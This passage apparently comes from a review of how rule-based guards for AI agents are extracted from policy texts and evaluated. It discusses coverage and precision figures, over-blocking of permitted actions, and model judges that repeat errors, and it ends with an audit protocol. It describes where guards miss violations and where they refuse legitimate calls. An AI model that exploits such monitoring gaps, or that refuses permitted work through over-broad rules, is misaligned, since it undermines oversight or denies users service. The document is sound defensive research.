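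The proof also doesn't show that the function's arguments are accurate. While the agent works, a language model fills them in from the agent's inputs and outputs. One such argument is an email's list of recipients. If the model misses an outside address, the function applies the rule correctly to an incomplete list and approves the email.

With GPT-4o, VeriGuard outperformed GuardAgent on both of the tests that Xiang and colleagues built for GuardAgent, correctly classifying every hospital case and 95.1% of the web cases. About 9% of its refusals in the web test were wrong. These tests use short, ready-made rules, so they don't show how VeriGuard would handle a long policy document. They also don't isolate the benefit of the proof. An ablation on prompt injection and similar attacks doesn't isolate it either, because the attack success rate had already reached zero before the researchers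 added the proof step.

### Looking for disagreement between two versions

A contract is useful only if it can differ from the code. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea by having a model formalise the same passage twice, and then searches for cases where the two versions disagree. MANTRA produces tests for agents rather than guards, but the method would work for either.

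GPT-5.4 first invents a scenario from a few passages of a manual and writes checks for it, such as which tools the agent must call and in what order. Separately, it writes a "world model" of the same passages, which lists what must be true before each tool may run and what changes afterwards. The SMT solver Z3 then searches all sequences of up to 16 tool calls in two directions. It first looks for a sequence that passes all the checks but breaks a precondition in the world model, which suggests that a check is missing or that the world model is too strict. It then tests whether any single check is too strict. For check c_j, it asks whether some sequence satisfies

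W ∧ (every check except c_j) ∧ ¬c_j

where W is the world model. If so, the world model allows a sequence that only c_j rejects, and a language model decides whether to remove that check.

In one example, an employee asks for a monitor that is in stock. The manual requires the agent to check the inventory and then assign a warehouse picker. The first draft of the checks required both calls but not their order. Z3 returned a sequence that passed the checks but violated the world model because the agent assigned the picker first. The language model that reviews such conflicts added the missing order, which resolved the conflict.

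Disagreement was common. Across six manuals, only 297 of 703 scenarios passed both searches after up to five rounds of repairs. The researchers read these and kept 285. When the two versions conflict, a language model decides which one to change, so a wrong decision can leave both with the same error.

Anand and colleagues report that they never found the model making the same mistake in both versions, but an example in their appendix gives reason for doubt. One test, based on a manual for treating patients in a video game, concerns a patient with a faint glow. The passage printed beside it prescribes anti-radiation medication for that symptom, but the test requires the agent to give bed rest. Unless another part of the manual overrides this passage, neither the solver nor the researchers detected the error.

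Two versions can also share an error without any misreading if both are built from the same incomplete sample. According to the manual, diabetic patients need insulin or a food high in glucose, such as cookies. A separate passage lists other suitable foods. MANTRA had sampled only the first passage, so the finished check accepted only cookies. The solver could not detect the error because the world model came from the same sample. The researchers caught it by hand.

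Agreement also means little when one version is nearly empty. For a request to book a business trip, the world model always allows the booking tool to run, so comparing the checks with it can never show that they omit a precondition.

Using a different model for each version might help, but probably less than expected, because models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found similar overlap on other tasks, with more overlap among more accurate models.

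Both results rest at least partly on multiple-choice questions, which offer only a few wrong answers, so models that write rules freely may share fewer errors. NOMOS's closed vocabulary, however, limits the choices much as a multiple-choice test does. A second model would not have caught the error about the diabetic patient's cookies, because finding it required the other page of the manual.

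## Measuring extraction accuracy and coverage

Checks on individual rules can find faults, but they don't show how much of a policy the finished rules enforce. Papers usually report that share as "coverage", and two papers can report very different coverage figures for the same result.

### One policy, four coverage figures

Suppose a shop's policy has 40 clauses. A guard could check 24 of them using the data available at a tool call, while the other 16 require things like courtesy or good judgement. An extractor produces a matching rule for 20 of the 24. People then test the 20 rules and find that 15 allow and block exactly what their clauses require.

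| What counts as covered | Out of the 24 enforceable clauses | Out of all 40 clauses |
|---|---|---|
| The clause has a matching rule | 20/24 = 83% | 20/40 = 50% |
| The matching rule behaves as the clause demands | 15/24 = 62.5% | 15/40 = 37.5% |

A paper could call any of these figures coverage. The 83% shows only that the extractor is good at finding clauses, since it counts five faulty rules as successes. The 62.5% is a better measure of the extractor because it leaves out clauses that no guard could enforce and counts only rules that work. The shop also needs the 37.5%, because it has to secure the remaining 25 clauses some other way.

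Kang and colleagues audited PolicyGuard's checklists and reported two coverage figures for the airline policy: 98% when partly stated requirements are counted as covered, and 79% otherwise.

The denominator can also shrink without anyone noticing. If the extractor is also used to identify the enforceable clauses and finds only 21 of the 24, its 20 rules give a coverage of 95%. The preselected gold set for Policy→Tests has a similar weakness.

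None of the four figures counts rules that have no basis in the policy. If the extractor had invented six extra rules, coverage would stay the same, but only 15 of its 26 rules (58%) would be correct. A guard with those six rules might refuse customers for reasons not found in the shop's policy.

### Precision and recall with the labels swapped

Accuracy figures can be just as hard to interpret. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) reports 95.56% precision and 70.96% recall for rules that OpenAI's o1 wrote for a simulated household robot. Yu and colleagues later cited both figures as the closest measurement to their own.

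An AgentSpec rule has a trigger (such as the robot being about to pour something), a condition to check, and a response (such as stopping or asking the user). The benchmark pairs dangerous tasks with safe ones, such as pouring water onto a laptop and onto a houseplant. For these tasks, precision should be the share of stopped tasks that were dangerous, and recall should be the share of dangerous tasks that the rules stopped.

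Wang and colleagues describe the 95.56% as the share of risky cases that the rules stopped, which is recall. This is consistent with the benchmark's counts. It had 250 dangerous tasks, 25 of which served as examples for the model, and 215 of the remaining 225 is 95.56%.

The paper calculates the 70.96% after adding the safe tasks. The figure matches a precision of 215/303, which would mean that the rules also stopped 88 safe tasks. An unrelated percentage would match a whole number of tasks this closely only about 4% of the time, so the two labels are probably swapped. But the paper attributes the 70.96% to missed dangers, and it doesn't give the counts needed to confirm the swap.

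The labels affect what a buyer would conclude. With the published labels, the rules miss 29% of dangers and rarely stop anything safe. With the labels swapped, they miss about 4% of dangers, but nearly 30% of the tasks they stop are harmless. The paper describes errors of both kinds. One rule banned all pouring, so the robot couldn't water a plant, and another didn't classify heating a kettle full of wine as unsafe.

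Neither figure measures coverage of a policy document, because o1 wrote the rules from ten safety guidelines that Wang and colleagues had summarised by hand from the benchmark. A smaller test on self-driving cars is closer to extraction from law. o1 wrote rules for six driving requirements, most of them traffic laws, and the rules prevented violations in five of eight scenarios. One failure occurred because a rule applied the 30 km/h limit for fog and rain only in the fast lane. In a third test, on agents that run code, the generated rules caught 87.26% of risky programs. They missed some because o1 had treated only the files named in its examples as sensitive. Newer models might avoid these mistakes, but they would not fix the problems with the labels.

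### Coverage without a gold set

*SAGE* (Sedigin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) reports 82.6% coverage and 3.2% hallucination for 3,896 rules extracted from 115 business documents. The documents are guidelines for projects in which people label data. SAGE turns them into instructions for the labellers, job descriptions and seven other kinds of document. The extraction problem is the same as in guarding agents, although SAGE doesn't do that.

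Nobody had annotated the documents, so the researchers measured hallucination by comparing vectors that represent the meaning of each rule and each source sentence. A rule counts as supported if its similarity to the closest sentence is at least 0.65, and as hallucinated if it is below 0.40. On this measure, 84.8% of the rules were supported, 3.2% were hallucinated, and 12% fell in between. If none of that 12% had a basis in the source either, the hallucination rate would be 15.2%.

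High similarity doesn't guarantee the same meaning. "Accept images that show a face" and "Reject images that show a face" share almost every word, so a rule that reversed its source would probably count as supported. The researchers also chose their thresholds using the same documents they report results on. The measure is more useful for comparing two versions of one system. A version that extracted everything in one pass, without SAGE's checks, scored 15.7%.

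The 82.6% coverage figure is harder to use because the paper doesn't define it. The paper defines coverage for reading the files (SAGE processed 99.2% of pages) and for the finished documents (which reflect 93.7% of the approved rules). Neither definition fits the 82.6%, so it could refer to sentences, sections or requirements.

SAGE also has a language model score each rule and approve the good ones. To test this judge, experts labelled 300 rules without seeing its verdicts. The judge had a precision of 0.941 and a recall of 0.974, and it agreed with the experts on 93.33% of the rules (κ = 0.813). If a positive verdict means approval, these figures imply that it approved about 14 of the roughly 70 rules the experts had rejected, or one in five, and wrongly held back about six of the rules they had accepted.

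Even a perfect result would be weak evidence that the rules are faithful to their source, because no score directly compares a rule with its source sentence. The judge scores a rule's clarity, completeness, category, severity and fit with its audience. Of these, completeness comes closest to measuring faithfulness.

### Rules that compile

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *ActPlane* that GPT-5.5 translated 607 policies into rules and that all of them compiled, with only two needing a second attempt. The policies, such as a requirement to run the tests before committing code, come from instruction files that software projects keep for their agents. ActPlane enforces rules on coding agents from inside the operating system, so it can also stop a command that runs within a script.

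The researchers found 1,361 policies in the files of 64 projects. The translation covered the 607 (45%) that the operating system could enforce. The others concerned the contents of files or the agent's reasoning and style.

A rule can compile because its syntax is valid and still be wrong. For example, it may accept a test run from before the agent's last edit. Two language models checked all the translations for correctness and people checked 100, but the paper gives no error rate.

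A second experiment offers better evidence. For each of 38 policies, the researchers prepared two permitted sequences of actions and three that broke the policy. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the rules for this test. ActPlane detected 77% of the 114 violations and wrongly interfered with 18 of the 76 permitted sequences, or 24%. Overly broad rules caused 17 of these 18 errors. When the researchers removed the messages explaining each intervention, only one error remained, so mistaken advice may have caused more of these errors than blocking did.

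The model then revised the rules using evidence from the 28 violations that the system had failed to correct, and the new rules dealt with 26 of them. The researchers tested the revisions on the same 28 sequences, so a revised rule could have become too broad without this test showing it.

### A regulation applied to real records

*PRIME* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) controls what an agent may conclude from a record, not which tools it may call. Its program lists the combinations of checks that justify each conclusion, and separate software rejects a conclusion if no combination is complete. It let through no unjustified conclusions on 480 benchmark tasks, but Khosravi and Huo explain that this result was guaranteed because the same program defined the right answers.

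They also tested programs generated from a US regulation, 42 CFR Part 11, which requires the sponsors of clinical trials to report results. Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from 2024, wrote several candidate programs. The researchers chose one using 600 trial registrations, then tested it on 1,999 others from different sponsors. The program could conclude that a trial must report results, that the results are due, or that the sponsor submitted them late. An independent public tracker that uses data from the same registry supplied the reference answers, which are not legal rulings.

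The program reached a conclusion for 92.4% of the registrations. In 70 cases, or 3.5%, its conclusion was stronger than the tracker's. In 55 of these, the sponsor had filed a certification for which the regulation extends the deadline, and the program had left out the extensions. Sponsors that file such a certification therefore probably face a risk of error much higher than 3.5%, while other sponsors face a lower one.

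Khosravi and Huo prove a bound that helps locate such errors. If the surrounding software works as designed, then

P(wrong conclusion) ≤ P(wrong rules) + P(wrong facts)

Most of the error here came from the rules. If a company's guard relies on a model to interpret conversations, the error from interpretation could be much larger, so an audit should measure the two sources of error separately.

The 92.4% that the paper calls "coverage" is a share of registrations, not of the regulation's requirements. The error rate also depends on the denominator. A second program, which an AI coding assistant wrote, reached a conclusion for only 526 registrations, and about 36 of those conclusions (6.8%) were unsupported, compared with 3.8% for the first program. The second program looks more accurate than the first only when the unsupported conclusions are counted as a share of all registrations, which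 gives 1.8%. The paper also reports that the second program agreed with the tracker on 98.5% of the registrations it classified, which is impossible on these counts unless "classified" has a narrower meaning there.

### What the main systems report

The table compares what each system's evaluation measured. The rows use different units, so the figures can't rank the systems.

| System | Source text | Unit counted | Gold set made by | Accuracy | Coverage | Over-blocking | Failures listed |
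|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy→Tests | Laws and AI standards | Text span | Two annotators and a reviewer, from preselected text | Field similarity 0.24–0.30 | 55–76% of spans | Not reported | Dropped qualifiers, nested exceptions and others |
| ToolGuard | Airline policy | Passage linked to a tool | The researchers | Precision 0.88 | Recall 0.77 | 74% of calls on permitted tasks blocked, in a later test by Kang and colleagues | Faulty generated code |
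| PolicyGuard | Airline policy | Atomic requirement | The researchers | 5 of 48 items unfounded or too strict | 34 of 43 exact, 8 partial | 41% of calls on permitted tasks blocked | Items that are too strict |
| ShieldAgent | Company handbooks and regulations | Violation of an extracted rule | Annotators, for agent runs only | Rule recall 90.1% | Not reported | 4.8% false positives | Not counted |
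| LogiSafetyGen | Two regulations and a standard | Formula | The researchers, reviewing its output | 73.9% accepted | Not reported | Not applicable | Checks order, not amounts |
| FORGE | Airline and retail policies | Benchmark task | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Three kinds named, none counted |
| Mondl and colleagues' Cedar rules | Medical policy | Recorded agent run | Not reported | Not reported | 94–100% of ordinary runs with a write blocked | Not reported | Corrected errors, in comments |
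| AutoCedar | 200 texts written from specifications | Whole policy | Software, from the specifications | 89.0% equivalent | Part of the accuracy figure | 2 policies only too strict | Misread permissions |
| NOMOS | Airline and retail policies | Candidate rule | The researchers | 37% and 13% defective | Candidates from 6 of 8 and 8 of 12 sections | At least 4 of 43 airline refusals wrong | Five kinds, counted |
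| AgentSpec | Ten guidelines | Robot task | The benchmark | 95.56% of dangerous tasks stopped | Not reported | Unclear, because of the labels | Examples of both kinds |
| SAGE | 115 business documents | Rule | Nobody, except for the judge test | 3.2% below the similarity threshold | 82.6%, undefined | Not applicable | Gaps, duplicates, contradictions |
| ActPlane | Instruction files from 64 projects | Policy statement | Two models, with people checking 100 | All compile, error rate not reported | 607 of 1,361 policies | 18 of 76 permitted sequences | Too broad or too narrow |
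| PRIME | Clinical-trial regulation | Trial registration | Independent tracker | Unsupported conclusion for 3.5% of registrations | 92.4% of registrations | Not applicable | Omitted deadline extensions |

Only ToolGuard, PolicyGuard and AutoCedar compare their output with a reference that covers the whole source. The first two used versions of the same short airline policy, and AutoCedar's texts came from specifications that were already complete and consistent. Nair and Anish labelled every clause of two EU regulations but scored only the step of finding clauses. None of these evaluations shows what share of a full regulation or a long handbook becomes working rules.

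The Cedar row shows why coverage and over-blocking should be reported together. Without a matching test of permitted writes, its high coverage could come from a thorough policy or from one that blocks too many permitted writes to be usable.

### Why task success says little about the rules

Many papers report how much a guard raises an agent's benchmark score, but that score also depends on how the agent reacts when the guard refuses a call. In Kang and colleagues' test, the same ToolGuard guards raised one agent's score and lowered those of two others, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which recovered less reliably after a block. The test also couldn't measure how well ToolGuard assigns clauses to tools, because people had made those assignments.

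In PRIME, more thorough checking made the same rules look worse. With the same generated program, 0.3% of 600 registrations received an unsupported conclusion when the agent chose where to stop checking, compared with 3.2% when software ran the remaining checks. The agent often stopped at a weaker conclusion, so it rarely reached the faulty part of the program.

Yu and colleagues found that 52 of the 239 successful retail runs without a guard broke at least one of their hand-written rules, compared with 11 of 229 with the guard. Task success fell slightly with the guard, from 52.4% to 50.2%, but the share of runs that succeeded without a violation rose from 41.0% to 47.8%. That gain shrinks to 0.7 points if one yes can cover several announced changes, rather than each change requiring a separate yes.

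Sankar and colleagues saw no significant change in task success with LeanGuard, even though the guard stopped every call that its rules forbid. Someone who looked only at the score would conclude that the guard had done nothing. Benchmarks also test only the clauses that their tasks involve, so a rule for any other clause can be missing or wrong without lowering the score.

### Models as judges of extraction

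When a model checks rules it wrote, it may misread the source the same way twice. In the shop example, five of the 20 matching rules are faulty. If the model approves all 15 good rules and repeats the misreading behind four of the faulty ones, it approves 19 of 20, and the reported accuracy would be 95% when the true figure is 75%. GPT-4o's vagueness ratings of its own rules for ShieldAgent have this weakness.

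A separate model is better, but it can't serve as the reference on its own. When Yu and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.5's verdicts with those of their hand-written checker, κ was −0.01 with the full policy in the prompt, so the two agreed no more often than chance. The researchers checked the disputed facts against the recorded conversations and found four cases where the judge had treated a booking made 23 hours earlier as too old for the 24-hour cancellation window. In seven others, it cited a missing check for flown segments, although every flight was still in the future.

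The same audit found that the hand-written rules didn't properly cover where refunds may go or exchanges for an identical item. After the researchers added rules for both, the measured violation rate in retail rose from 27.7% to 30.8% without the guard and from 3.3% to 6.9% with it, so the original rules had missed about half of the guarded agent's violations. Human gold sets therefore need checking too, preferably by someone who tries to explain each disagreement instead of just counting them.

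### What a correct translation would be

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers, proposes a criterion called mutual entailment. Let N be the policy in natural language and P its formal version. They must agree on every action *a* in every state *s* that the system can reach:

N permits *a* in *s* if and only if P permits *a* in *s*

The guard is too lax if P permits something that N forbids, and it over-blocks if P forbids something that N permits. A rule that cites the right clause, or compiles, may still make both errors.

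Nobody can check this criterion directly, because only P gives a definite answer for every action. A policy against sharing "sensitive data" may never define the term, so two careful readers can disagree about whether a particular file counts. The airline's confirmation clause caused such a dispute. An automated procedure that compares N with P has to interpret N first, so its result is only probably right.

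The paper suggests three ways to relax the criterion and describes each as an open problem. The first is grounding, which means specifying what the policy's words refer to, such as which files are sensitive and which websites the company trusts. The survey by Zheng and colleagues suggests that this takes considerable work. Of the 1,127 coding policies for which software could detect compliance, 74% depended on facts outside the text, such as which command runs a project's tests.

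The second relaxation restricts how people may write the source or the formal policy, to make comparing them more reliable. The third allows some difference between N and P but requires the translation method to bound it and to keep refining P as the task changes.

Testing can put a modest upper limit on a guard's error rate. Suppose an auditor draws 299 actions at random from normal use, and people agree on the right decision for each. If the guard decides all of them correctly, the auditor can be 95% confident that it gets fewer than 1% of such actions wrong, because 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. The limit applies only to actions like those in the sample. An attacker would look for different ones, and the sample may miss rare exceptions.

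### An audit protocol

A company that wants to know whether its extracted rules work could proceed as follows:

1. **Fix the denominator.** Before running the extractor, people list every requirement in the source and mark those that a guard could enforce with the available tools and data. The list stays the same for every system and every run. For a long document, they can draw clauses at random, but small samples give rough answers. If 15 of 24 sampled clauses pass, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 79%.

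2. **Annotate independently.** Two people interpret each clause without seeing the extracted rules and report how often they agree. Where the text allows two readings, the owner of the policy picks one and records the decision.

3. **Test permitted and forbidden actions.** Every enforceable clause gets at least one action of each kind, plus one for every exception. Permitted actions close to the boundary are the most useful, such as cancelling a booking after 23 hours. The tests run on the guard alone, so that an agent's behaviour can't hide a faulty rule. A clause counts as covered only if the guard passes all its tests.

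4. **Count errors by type.** Missing rules, invented rules, dropped exceptions, wrong tools and wrong facts need different repairs. The count should also show whom each error affects, since a single omission can cause most of the harm, as the missing deadline extensions did in PRIME.

5. **Repeat the extraction.** The auditor runs the extractor at least five times with the same model and settings, and reports the lowest and highest results as well as the average. The rules that go into service need their own test, because the average describes no actual guard.

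6. **Extract again after amendments.** When the source changes, people update the list of requirements and rerun all the tests, including those for clauses whose wording stayed the same. A new definition or a moved exception can change what an untouched clause requires, and a fresh extraction can break a rule that used to work.
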